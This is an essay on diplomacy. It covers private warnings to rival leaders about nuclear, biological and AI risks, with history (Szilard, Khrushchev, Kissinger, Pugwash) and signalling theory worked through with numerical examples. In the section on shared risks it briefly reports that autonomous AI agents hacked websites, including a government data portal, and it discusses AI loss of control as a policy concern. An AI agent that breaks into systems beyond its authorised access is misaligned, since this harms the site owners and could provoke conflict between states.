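# Private diplomacy with the leaders of non-democratic great powers on catastrophic technology risks

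## The idea of warning a rival's leaders in private

Private diplomacy on catastrophic technology risks is the practice of warning a rival power's leaders, out of public view, that a new technology could bring disaster on both countries. The messenger may be a government official but is often a scientist or business leader who holds no office. People have given such warnings about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In a non-democratic great power, such as the Soviet Union or present-day China, the messenger faces extra difficulties because a few people make the decisions and those around them may risk a lot by disagreeing.

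A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, harming its developers as well as their rivals. A private warning is a message about such a risk that a state or its citizens give to a rival's leaders or their advisers out of public view. Three Americans tried something close to this in April 2026. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing to argue that AI systems may become too autonomous and too capable for people to oversee and correct. Two of them had held security posts in Washington, but none still spoke for the government. They gave talks at two conferences and spoke privately with researchers, officials and people from industry over meals and in side meetings.

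### Warnings, threats and offers

A warning is easy to confuse with other unwelcome messages between governments. Imagine two rival states, Arvia and Belmar, whose laboratories both grow the same dangerous virus.

- A private warning: Arvia's chief virologist visits the science adviser of Belmar's president and tells him that the virus has infected four vaccinated technicians in her own laboratory. She asks for nothing in return.
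- A threat: Arvia's ambassador tells the president that Arvia will stop its grain shipments unless Belmar closes its laboratory by spring.
- A negotiating offer: Arvia will close its laboratory if Belmar closes its own and lets inspectors in.
- Propaganda: Arvia's radio service tells Belmar's citizens, in their own language, that their president is brewing a plague. The broadcasters want listeners to turn against him, and a false story would serve them as well as a true one.
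- An intelligence leak: Arvian spies have stolen a report on an accident at Belmar's laboratory, and one of them passes it to a newspaper. The report may be accurate, but Belmar's president learns of it along with everyone else, and his first concern is probably to find out how it got out.

The difference between a warning and a threat has drawn the most theoretical attention. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), which applied game theory to bargaining and war, defines a threat as a claim that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only reporting what he would have every reason to do. If he says that he will shoot, he has to convince the trespasser that he would act against his own interest. Schelling proposes calling the first statement a "warning", and he adds that a warning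 can benefit both sides, because it improves the hearer's understanding and so prevents an outcome neither wants. The idea of a private warning about technology is somewhat wider than Schelling's, which concerns the speaker's own likely response. The virologist's warning is about what a virus will do whatever Arvia decides.

Reichberg and Syse, in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, draw a similar distinction by asking what a speaker commits to. Someone who makes a threat commits himself to an action and directs the hearer to do something, while someone who gives a warning commits himself only to the truth of what he says. In an example they borrow from Martin Gunderson, a dancer is warning his partner if he tells her that he will step on her foot by accident unless she keeps time, and threatening her if he tells her that he will do it on purpose.

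A warning can change a leader's decision by raising his estimate of a risk, whereas a threat or an offer leaves that estimate alone and changes what he stands to lose or gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapons programme is worth 10 to a leader and an accident would mean a loss of 1,000. If he puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000, his expected loss is 1, and he goes ahead. A warning that he believes might raise his estimate to 1 in 20. His expected loss would then be 50, more than the programme is worth to him, so he would have reason to stop without any added penalty or reward.

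In practice, warnings and threats are often hard to separate. Schelling points out that a state may commit itself to some painful response before telling its rival, so that its message is in effect a warning about a threat already in place. A rival may also mistake a warning for a threat, and Reichberg and Syse observe that people who never intended to do wrong take a threat as an insult to their honour. A badly delivered warning can therefore leave relations worse than saying nothing would have.

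A foreign government has no simple way to tell how much of a public speech on AI expresses worry and how much is a bid for influence. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. It also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which American listeners could easily take as aimed at them, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. A private message avoids some of this ambiguity because it has no other audiences.

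### What makes a risk shared

A technology risk is shared when an accident, an escape or a loss of control would harm the state that caused it as well as its rivals. A virus that leaks from Belmar's laboratory infects Belmar's own citizens first, but the next outbreak may cross the border, so Arvia has a selfish reason to tell Belmar about a safety flaw in the laboratory. With an ordinary military advantage, such as a quieter submarine, Belmar gains and Arvia loses, so Arvia has no selfish reason to tell Belmar that the hull is faulty.

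The central shared risk in AI is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree about how likely and how severe it would be. Past arms races are only a partial guide to this risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies two dangers that an AI race shares with earlier ones: the United States could lose, or it could provoke a conflict that turns nuclear. Developers losing control of their own system is a different danger from either. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* also notes that arms control dealt mainly with threats between states, whereas AI adds dangers from non-state groups and from systems whose aims differ from their makers' aims.

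A shared accident can also lead to war between the two powers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this risk. The American AI company OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche wrote that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

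Most dangerous technologies carry both a shared risk and a military advantage, which makes warnings about them hard to act on. The leader in the earlier example now expects to lose 50 from accidents and gain 10 from the programme, a net loss of 40. If he also believes that stopping alone would give his rival a lead and leave him with a loss of 60, he will continue, even though the warning has changed his mind about the danger. He would stop if he were confident that his rival would stop too.

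A private warning has more chance of working when the leader is thinking about the technology's dangers than when he is thinking about the advantages it offers. Zhao (2026), in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, criticizes the American and Chinese agenda for treating AI as a tool that is and will remain under control, which leaves the two governments arguing over who gets to use it. Even committed competitors can sometimes cooperate on safety, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because neither firm gains a military advantage by learning how the other prevents crashes, whereas a government might gain one by learning how a rival makes AI safe.

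### Why closed political systems are a special case

A closed political system is a state whose citizens cannot remove its leaders by free elections and whose press cannot openly contradict them. Few people make the decisions in such a state, so a messenger may largely succeed by convincing one or two of them, but has few other routes if he cannot reach them. In an open system, a foreign scientist who cannot get an appointment can publish an article, which journalists or opposition politicians may take up. In a closed one, censors can stop the article, and the leader may see only the summary his officials choose to write. Even an adviser who finds the warning convincing may soften or withhold it to protect himself, because passing it on means telling his superior that a favoured programme is dangerous.

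This is a simplified picture, and a country can be more open on some subjects than on others. Chinese scientists discuss AI catastrophe quite freely, so a foreigner who warns of it in Beijing is not breaking a taboo. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a compilation by MIRI, an American advocacy group that favours international agreement on AI, quotes the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao warning of "existential risks" from AI. It also quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.

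A private warning may still be misunderstood because the two sides use the same words differently. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable", but that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" in Shanghai was new. A few years earlier, a Chinese official could have readily agreed with an American's warning about losing control of AI while thinking it was about one of those other concerns.

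Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was more direct when he visited China in 2023. According to the South China Morning Post, he said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the power of the Communist Party, and that he thought the point "resonated". The argument suits its audience because it presents the danger as a threat to the Party's own rule. The evidence that it worked is thin, since it comes from Musk himself, who conceded in Edgerton's account that he has "some vested interests in China". MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) adds that, according to Reuters, he also met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, though neither Musk nor the Chinese government made the meeting public. In January 2025 Ding told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition among countries over AI would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a large,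 obvious danger that people ignore. Ding could have got the idea from Musk, but he could also have got it from Chinese scientists, who had been voicing similar fears for well over a year.

Either side can warn the other, and leaders of democracies also resist unwelcome warnings. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he said that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" and seemed to stand by his opposition to guardrails. In Shenzhen that November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An elected president can dismiss a warning as easily as a party leader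 can, but he cannot stop his critics from repeating it. The same month, a Democratic congresswoman, Yassamin Ansari, shared an AI executive's essay on losing control of the technology and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for private warnings depends on seven claims, each of which could be false in a particular instance.

1. A channel reaches the leader or advisers he trusts. An official or a private visitor can carry the message, but it has to arrive with someone whose judgement counts.
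2. The leader can believe a warning that comes from a rival. Schelling saw the difficulty of conveying true information credibly as the main thing that warnings and threats have in common. Some Chinese observers, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, suspect that the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small, in order to constrain others.
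3. The leader's own system can confirm the danger, and the danger touches his interests. His scientists must be able to check the claim and be willing to report what they find.
4. He can act on the warning without losing face, that is, his standing in the eyes of colleagues, subjects and foreign governments. Privacy should help, since fewer people see him change course.
5. The talk carries over into policy. At Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary said, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, yet VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found the understanding in no written statement.
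6. The other side does not merely conceal or exploit. A leader could agree warmly, note what his rival fears and continue in secret.
7. The warning does not speed up the race. Anyone who describes a technology as able to destroy a country is also advertising its power.

The first five premises concern whether a warning does any good, and the last two whether it does harm. If each of the first five had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, a warning would succeed about one time in three. Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too low. A trusted adviser who brings the message provides both the channel and much of the credibility, and if the leader's own scientists confirm the danger, it hardly matters whether he believes the foreigner. Even a one-in-three chance would justify the small travel expense, provided that a failed warning does no harm, which premises 6 and 7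 have to establish.

### Rival views

People who have thought about these exchanges disagree mostly about which premise is weak. The most optimistic view, found in Musk's account of his visit, is that a leader can be persuaded directly once someone shows him what he stands to lose.

Others expect experts to change policy slowly from below. Kelly and colleagues say they used their own trip to quietly test ideas and build relationships for a more serious dialogue later.

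A third view is that states act only when it is in their interest and each side can verify that the other is keeping an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) holds that international restraint on AI requires the major powers to trust each other enough to accept mutual verification, and suggests that they begin by sharing facts such as the location of large data centres.

The most hostile view is that talking helps the adversary. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He argues that only tighter export controls and a wider American lead would make it bargain in good faith. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon, and he would permit a dialogue confined to safety,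 but he does not expect it to change any minds in Beijing.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, starts from equally unsentimental assumptions but reaches a different conclusion. He too thinks that each government will decide by "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest", and that trust between them is unrealistic. But a government can only calculate with what it knows, and Sheehan argues that dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. He also acknowledges the risk in premise 7, because explaining how to test an AI system for a dangerous ability can come close to explaining how to build one. He therefore proposes sharing selectively, and argues that a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

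## Channels that reach leaders, from official talks to private visitors

A private warning does nothing unless it reaches the leader or an adviser he trusts. Diplomats usually sort the channels by who is speaking.

- Track one: talks between officials acting for their governments. This includes the démarche, a formal representation by one government to another, which an ambassador often delivers confidentially.
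- Back channel: a confidential line between governments that bypasses their ordinary diplomatic machinery.
- Track 1.5: talks that mix private experts with officials attending in a personal capacity.
- Track two: talks between people who hold no office but have expertise and access to those who do.

Occasionally someone who holds no office meets a foreign leader alone. None of the four labels fits this very well, so it has its own row in the table below.

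| Channel | Who sends the speaker | Who hears about it afterwards | What his government can deny | What authority he has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track one | His government | His ministry, and often allies and the press | Very little, though it may keep the content secret | Whatever his instructions allow |
| Back channel | The leader or a close aide | A handful of people, sometimes not including the foreign ministry | That the conversation took place | Potentially a lot, if he really speaks for the leader |
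| Track 1.5 | A host institute, with his ministry's permission if he is an official | The ministries of the officials present | That its officials were stating policy | None formally, though listeners will draw conclusions from his job |
| Track two | A university, academy or foundation | The sponsor, and any officials the participants brief | Any connection with what he proposed | None |
| Private visit | Nobody, or the host who invites him | Whoever he decides to tell, and the host's staff | That he spoke for it | None |

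The more authority a speaker has, the harder it is for his government to disown what he says. If Arvia's ambassador warns Belmar's president about the virus, the president knows that Arvia stands behind the claim. He also knows that Arvia will treat his answer as Belmar's position, so he will probably say little until his officials have drafted a reply. But he risks almost nothing by asking a visiting virologist a naive question.

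### Leaders and back channels

The speaker with the most authority is another leader. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, visited the United States in September 1959, and President Dwight Eisenhower spoke to him privately at the White House, with only one other person on each side. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Eisenhower said he wanted to raise something he felt very personally and expected no immediate answer. He told Khrushchev that he could become the greatest political figure in history because he had tremendous power over a whole group of states. Eisenhower said his own power covered only one nation, since America's allies had their own ways of doing things, and that he had just sixteen months left in office. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union wanted peace too, but that one side could not achieve it alone.

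Eisenhower's authority was beyond doubt, but he gave Khrushchev very little to act on. The record of their talk contains no mention of a weapon, a possible accident or a proposal. It also shows how hard it is for a president to speak as a private person. Akalovsky, the American who sat in, had drafted the memorandum by the next day, and within a week a White House aide had approved it as a secret document with limited distribution.

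A back channel gives up some of that formality for secrecy. In 1961 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met many times in secret with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working in Washington under cover as a journalist. They passed messages between the White House and Khrushchev and helped set up the Vienna summit that June. Neither man was a diplomat, but each was useful because of whom he could reach. Secrecy is a drawback when the message is a warning about a technology, because so few people know of the conversation. Belmar's president might hear about the virus from his brother within the hour, but neither could judge whether the story was plausible, and the scientists who could might never hear it.

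### Where track two came from

The term "track two" is much newer than the practice. Davidson and Montville, a psychiatrist and an American diplomat, introduced it in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981), an article in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. They defined it as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and described it as strategically optimistic, on the assumption that people can ease a conflict by appealing to each other's good will and reasonableness. Most of the article was about the psychology of violent conflict.

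Montville later wrote a more practical definition, which he repeats in *Track Two Diplomacy* (Montville, 2006). In this definition, track two assists leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the demands of formal bargaining, and tries to change public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace. It is in no way a substitute for official relations. A private warning involves only the first task, assisting leaders, because it is addressed to a few people at the top. It also requires less optimism than the 1981 definition does, since Belmar's president can care about a virus that kills vaccinated people without feeling any good will towards Arvia.

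Talks can move from one track to another. According to Montville, the contacts that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as an unofficial initiative by a Norwegian scholar and ended as full official diplomacy. People also classify the same talks differently. Montville classes the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue as track two, while others call it track 1.5 because serving officials attend in a private capacity. Susan Shirk, who later became a State Department official, founded the dialogue, which has brought together participants from China, Japan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas since 1993.

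### A track-two meeting, step by step

Practice varies, but a meeting between virologists from Arvia and Belmar might go like this.

1. Sponsor. An Arvian university agrees to host twelve people, and a foundation pays for it. The choice of funder matters, since Belmar would have good reason to distrust a conference on dangerous viruses paid for by an Arvian vaccine company.
2. Invitations. The university picks the Arvians and Belmar's academy of sciences picks the Belmarians. Both look for people who understand the viruses and whose calls a minister will return. Someone with only one of these qualities is much less useful.
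3. Official briefing. The Arvian chairwoman visits her foreign ministry before the meeting. An official tells her which subjects are delicate and asks her to find out whether Belmar would accept a telephone line for reporting accidents. She can agree to ask, but if she carries too many such questions, the Belmarians will reasonably treat her as an envoy.
4. Non-attribution. She opens by stating the Chatham House Rule, which takes its name from a London institute. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or whom that person works for. This gives some protection to a Belmarian who admits that his laboratory has had a leak.
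5. The session. The first morning goes to prepared papers, many of which repeat national positions. Over dinner the Arvian virologist describes her four infected technicians, and a Belmarian asks which vaccine they had received and how long before. The next day a small group writes down several ways of reporting accidents, without recording who suggested which.
6. Reports. The chairwoman writes two pages for the foreign ministry and telephones an official she knows. The Belmarians write a longer report for their academy, which forwards it to a government committee. If Belmar's president hears of the meeting at all, he probably gets a few sentences.

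The last step differs most between the two countries. The Arvians choose whether to report, while the Belmarians almost certainly have to.

### The Pugwash conferences

The best-known meetings of this kind are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in July 1957, long before the term "track two" was in use. Two years earlier, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had published a manifesto urging scientists to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear weapons. Russell called the first conference, and Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, paid for it. Eaton offered his estate near the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia after the American government refused visas to scientists from Eastern Europe (Bernstein, *Leo Szilard*, 1987). Twenty-two scientists came, three of them from the Soviet Union.

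Participants attended as individuals and did not vote on behalf of their countries. They named a continuing committee to keep the meetings going. Within weeks, the physicist Leo Szilard used the committee by sending a memorandum to one of its members, the biochemist Eugene Rabinowitch, and to Alexander Topchiev of the Soviet Academy of Sciences (Szilard 1957).

The founders of Pugwash disagreed about its purpose. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Russell wanted to expand it into a mass movement, while Szilard wanted the talks to remain private, and Szilard's view prevailed. He based it on how people behaved at the first meeting. In an account he drafted that August, which appears in *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, he praised informal discussions in which a man could listen and "respond with a frown or a smile without having to say anything". This helps a scientist from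 a closed political system, who can let an American know that an idea is hopeless without saying anything his government could hold against him.

Szilard came to think that even Pugwash was too formal and that only smaller meetings produced open exchanges. In 1960 he urged that a few American and Soviet scientists hold informal talks after the main conference in Moscow, though he left the arrangements to others. The Pugwash conferences have continued, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with their leader, Joseph Rotblat, partly for contributing to arms control.

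### When only one side is unofficial

American professors at Pugwash could criticise their own government and return to their jobs, but their Soviet colleagues needed permission to travel and belonged to an academy that the state funded and supervised. In a 1962 memorandum, kept in a file of letters to and from the Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation (1960), Szilard proposed that Americans and Russians spend several months studying how to keep peace in a disarmed world. He wrote that the study would be useless unless the Russians were free to speak their minds, but he was satisfied that they would do so "if instructed by their government".

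A government that allows its people to speak frankly can withdraw that permission, and a visitor cannot easily tell a personal opinion from an assigned one. When Szilard stayed on in Moscow for about a month after the 1960 conference, none of his Soviet colleagues brought up nuclear tests, though some had been passionately interested in them two years earlier. They still wanted to talk about large-scale disarmament. Over tea, with only an interpreter present, a senior academician named Fedorov assured him that the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament because it would free money for housing and for twenty dams in Africa like the one at Aswan.

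The scientists may have lost interest in tests, but it seems more likely that they had noticed a change in policy. Either way, Szilard learned enough to seriously doubt that Moscow would accept a test ban, and he told his friends in Washington, who had hoped to hear that it would.

The same arrangement can help a foreigner with a warning to deliver, because what he tells a researcher at a state institute will probably go into a report to officials, whether or not the researcher agrees with it. In China, for instance, one of the main foreign-policy research institutes belongs to the Ministry of State Security. An American who speaks there should assume that he is addressing the Chinese government, but his hosts cannot assume that he will report what they say to his own.

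American participants were not completely independent either. Szilard complained in the same memorandum that the State Department had already stopped one project after the Soviet Academy accepted it, and he feared that the department would stop another by refusing passports or visas.

### Szilard and Khrushchev, 1960

Szilard had his most striking success without the help of any institute. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later drafted the letter in which Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. By the autumn of 1960 he held no office and was being treated for bladder cancer at Memorial Hospital in New York.

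In September 1959, according to Bernstein, Szilard sent Khrushchev an advance copy of his essay "How to live with the bomb and survive", and the following summer he asked Khrushchev to support informal meetings between Soviet and American scientists. When Szilard learned that Khrushchev was coming to New York for the United Nations session, he sent him his telephone and room numbers at the hospital and invited him to call. Khrushchev asked Szilard to come to him instead, and they met on 5 October 1960. In a speech kept in the Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation file, Szilard later recalled that Khrushchev's staff had scheduled fifteen minutes and that the conversation lasted two hours.

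Szilard began by saying that whoever won the coming presidential election, the new government would try to reach an understanding on stopping the arms race. Khrushchev answered seriously that he believed this too. They then discussed Berlin, regional police forces under international control, further private talks between Soviets and Americans, and a direct line between Moscow and Washington. Szilard had brought a razor as a present and promised to keep sending blades as long as there was no war, to which Khrushchev replied that if war came, nobody would have time to shave.

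Accounts differ on whether Khrushchev agreed to the direct line. Bernstein, working from Szilard's notes, says only that the two men discussed it, while *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, which relies on a biography, reports that Khrushchev agreed to it. The two governments set one up in 1963. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with teletype machines at each end and a backup radio link through Tangier. But Szilard was only one of several people who had suggested it, including Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, who raised it with Khrushchev in person during a visit to the United States. Both governments had also learned during the Cuban missile crisis how slowly their messages travelled. Szilard may have helped make the idea familiar to Khrushchev, but there is no good evidence that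 he caused the agreement.

Szilard had more difficulty getting his report heard in Washington. He gave it to William Foster, a vice president of the chemical company Olin Mathieson and an adviser to Richard Nixon, then vice president and a presidential candidate. Foster had already seen Szilard's earlier correspondence with Khrushchev and had told Nixon that scientists' meetings could be useful if the Americans were chosen wisely. He had summarized the letters to save Nixon's time, and he admitted to Szilard that the summary had lost some of their spirit. Foster heard about the conversation with Khrushchev on 11 October and then outlined it to Nixon's chief of staff, who made no commitments. Foster warned Szilard that he himself might not see Nixon for some time because of the campaign.

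Szilard also wrote to Nixon to ask for an interview. In November, James Hughes of Nixon's office promised to try to arrange something after the election (Hughes and Szilard, 1960). But Szilard was about to leave for Moscow, and Nixon's office then asked him to get in touch when he returned, by which time John F. Kennedy was president.

Kennedy's officials were not much more receptive. In 1961 Szilard offered to fly to Moscow with a plan for Berlin, and they turned him down. He then tried to set up what he called the "angels project", in effect a track 1.5 meeting between junior American officials and government consultants and their Soviet counterparts. Foster, who now headed the government's new arms control agency, barred its staff and advisers from taking part. The Soviets withdrew in August 1963, and Szilard gave up the following February.

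Oddly, Szilard found it easier to reach Khrushchev, the leader of a closed political system, than Nixon, his own vice president. Khrushchev could decide for himself to spend two hours with a sick physicist, while Nixon was busy with a campaign. This is encouraging for private warnings, which mostly don't need a reply, but discouraging for anything that requires an answer from both governments. Bernstein concludes that Szilard's efforts may have contributed slightly to a thaw in the Cold War, which seems about right.

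### Kissinger and Xi, 2023

Henry Kissinger was a much more prominent private citizen. He had helped normalise relations between the United States and China as secretary of state in the 1970s, and he was a hundred years old when he flew to Beijing in July 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger's 'heart-to-heart' talks with Xi Jinping* describes a "private trip" that he had been planning for at least two months. He met Xi at a state guest house and also saw the defence minister, Li Shangfu, and the senior foreign-policy official, Wang Yi. Xi did not meet the two serving American officials who visited Beijing that month, the treasury secretary Janet Yellen and the climate envoy John Kerry.

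The State Department said that Kissinger did not represent the government, but Chinese officials had told the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, about Kissinger's plans a month before the visit. The newspaper's source said both sides expected Kissinger to report his impressions to Washington. Xi could therefore assume that his words would reach the US government, which could still disown anything Kissinger said.

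The conversation with Wang shows why it might want to. Wang delivered a stern message about Taiwan, and Kissinger answered that he believed the United States would not betray its commitment to the one-China principle. Nobody had authorised Kissinger to make a statement about American policy, and the Chinese foreign ministry published what he said.

Kissinger reportedly also discussed AI on the trip, but the Chinese statements that the South China Morning Post quotes do not mention it. They are about Taiwan, old friendships and the need for the two countries to get along. If Kissinger warned Xi about AI, he did so privately, so outsiders have little way of knowing what he said or what Xi thought of it.

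Eisenhower, Szilard and Kissinger each reached the top leader, which satisfies the first premise. Eisenhower had the most authority of the three but was the least specific. Szilard, who had no authority, spent two hours discussing particular arrangements with Khrushchev, partly because neither man was conceding anything by doing so.

### Whether private people should do this at all

One objection to private visitors is that a country should have only one foreign policy. If several prominent Americans tell Xi different things, he may follow the advice he likes best, or stop believing any of them. American law addresses this worry, at least on paper. In 1798 George Logan, a Quaker doctor from Philadelphia, went to Paris on his own to try to end a naval conflict between France and the United States. His political opponents in Congress responded the next year by passing the Logan Act.

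The Logan Act makes it a crime for an American citizen, without the US government's authority, to communicate with a foreign government or its agents in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American policy. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments in more than two centuries, and neither led to a conviction. The first, in 1803, was against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of a separate western country allied with France. The second, in 1852, was against a businessman who had written to the president of Mexico about a railway.

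A warning solely about a shared danger probably falls outside the act, because the speaker wants to influence a foreign government but not in a dispute with his own. The position is less clear if he also discusses a dispute, such as the one over American restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

The Logan Act, though unenforced, can deter a careful person from writing privately to a foreign leader. In 1947 Szilard wanted to send a private letter to Joseph Stalin, then the Soviet leader, through someone Stalin knew. The letter urged Stalin to speak directly to the American people and offer a general settlement. *To Stalin* explains that Szilard first asked the attorney general for permission under the Act, noting that the letter did not touch on any specific dispute. He said he would probably postpone publishing the letter indefinitely if he could send it. He did not get permission, so he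 published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

People who defend private channels reply that they are useful because they lack authority. Szilard complained in 1947 that Americans and Russians who did not have to represent their governments were not exchanging ideas. He made the same point to Foster in 1962, when he asked him not to endorse a joint study because it would then lose its private character. A working paper that listed several ways to secure peace, and when each would fail, would belong to neither country, so both governments could consider it without seeming to accept the other's proposal.

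This reply is stronger for warnings than for negotiations. Someone who offers a deal needs the power to carry it out, whereas someone who gives a warning vouches only for its truth, as Reichberg and Syse observed. So the Arvian virologist needs good data on her technicians far more than a letter from her foreign ministry.

Business interests are a more serious problem, because they give the listener a reason to doubt the data. Kissinger ran a consulting firm that did not publish its client list, and Musk was building cars in Shanghai when he warned Chinese leaders about superintelligence. A warning from someone with such an interest can still be true, and the interest may even help him get the appointment. But a businessman who needs his host's favour will be tempted to leave out whatever the host would least like to hear, and both governments have to allow for that in his account of the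 meeting. A visitor can reduce the problem by telling his own government about his interests before he leaves and by taking along someone who has none.

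## Whether a warning from a rival can be believed

A leader has even more reason to doubt a warning from a rival government than one from a businessman. Arvia would like Belmar to fall behind in virus research, so it would probably call Belmar's research dangerous even if it were safe. Belmar's president knows this and more or less expects the warning, so hearing it gives him little reason to change his mind.

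Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off, whether the message is true or false. Cheap talk is often believable. When a driver signals a left turn, for example, other drivers believe him because he doesn't want a collision either. Cheap talk is harder to believe when the sender would gain from a false message.

### How much a costless message can convey

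Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn from a better-informed sender whose interests differ from his own. In their model, the sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and says only which range the truth falls in. The more their interests diverge, the fewer ranges the sender can credibly use, until his message conveys nothing.

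Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger can be anywhere from 0 to 100 and that Belmar's president starts out thinking every value equally likely. He wants his precautions to match the danger, but Arvia always wants them 10 points higher. If Arvia tells him that the danger is 40, he will suspect that it is really 30. But Arvia can credibly tell him whether the danger is above or below 30. If it says "below", he sets precautions at 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", he sets them at 65. When the danger is really 20, Arvia would like precautions of 30. Saying "above" would get it 65, which is further from 30 than 15 is, so it tells the truth. If Arvia wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly use three ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, the president would do best to ignore it.

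Laboratory subjects behave roughly as the model predicts. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged. Receivers' actions also matched the truth less often, though this effect was weak between neighbouring conditions and clear only between distant ones.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. If the players want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything, and if one player's gain is always the other's loss, the sender might as well talk nonsense. A warning about a shared danger falls between these extremes. Arvia wants Belmar to stop if the virus is dangerous, because an outbreak could cross the border. It also wants Belmar to stop if the virus is harmless, because Arvia would then keep its lead. Since Arvia would make the same request in both cases, the president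 can't tell from the request alone whether the virus is dangerous.

He needs some reason to think Arvia would regret a false warning. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, illustrates this with a job applicant who claims to have a lot of flying experience. An employer might doubt him if only his salary were at stake. But if the job is to fly the plane, an inexperienced applicant has good reason to admit it, because he would be on board if it crashed. Arvia could make its warning more believable in a similar way by offering to accept whatever limits it proposes for Belmar, since it would then be giving up useful research for nothing if the virus were harmless. This works less well if Arvia is behind, or expects to be soon, because it might then be happy for both sides to stop anyway. Some Chinese observers suspect this motive behind American proposals for AI guardrails.

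### Putting numbers on a warning

A rival's warning is weak evidence of danger if he would probably give it even if there were no danger. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a technology is catastrophically dangerous, and believes that his rival would warn him with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.80 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a warning should raise his estimate only to about 5.9 per cent.

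If there were 20,000 technologies like this one, the leader would expect 1,000 of them, or 5 per cent, to be dangerous. His rival would warn him about 950 of those and 15,200 of the 19,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of the 16,150 warnings, or about 5.9 per cent, would be true, so a warning would raise his estimate of the probability of danger by less than one percentage point.

The leader then asks his own scientists, who would confirm the danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. Among the technologies his rival warned him about, they confirm 855 of the 950 dangerous ones and 1,520 of the 15,200 harmless ones. He now puts the probability that the danger is real at 855 out of 2,375, or 36 per cent.

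| What the leader has heard | His belief that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| The rival's warning | 5.9% |
| His own scientists' confirmation, without a warning | 32% |
| Both | 36% |
| Both, if his scientists simply repeat the warning half the time | 10% |

Almost all of the increase in the leader's belief in the warning comes from his own scientists. But he might never have asked them without the rival's warning, so a warning can be useful for starting an investigation even when it is nearly worthless as evidence. This also makes the rival's task easier, because the rival only has to persuade the leader that the claim is worth checking.

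The 36 per cent figure assumes that, whether or not the danger is real, the rival's warning doesn't change how likely the scientists are to confirm it. This could easily be false. The scientists may have read the rival's papers and trusted his data, in which case the leader is partly hearing the same report twice. The last row of the table shows the result if the scientists do this half the time. If they always did it, the leader's belief that the danger is real would stay at 5.9 per cent.

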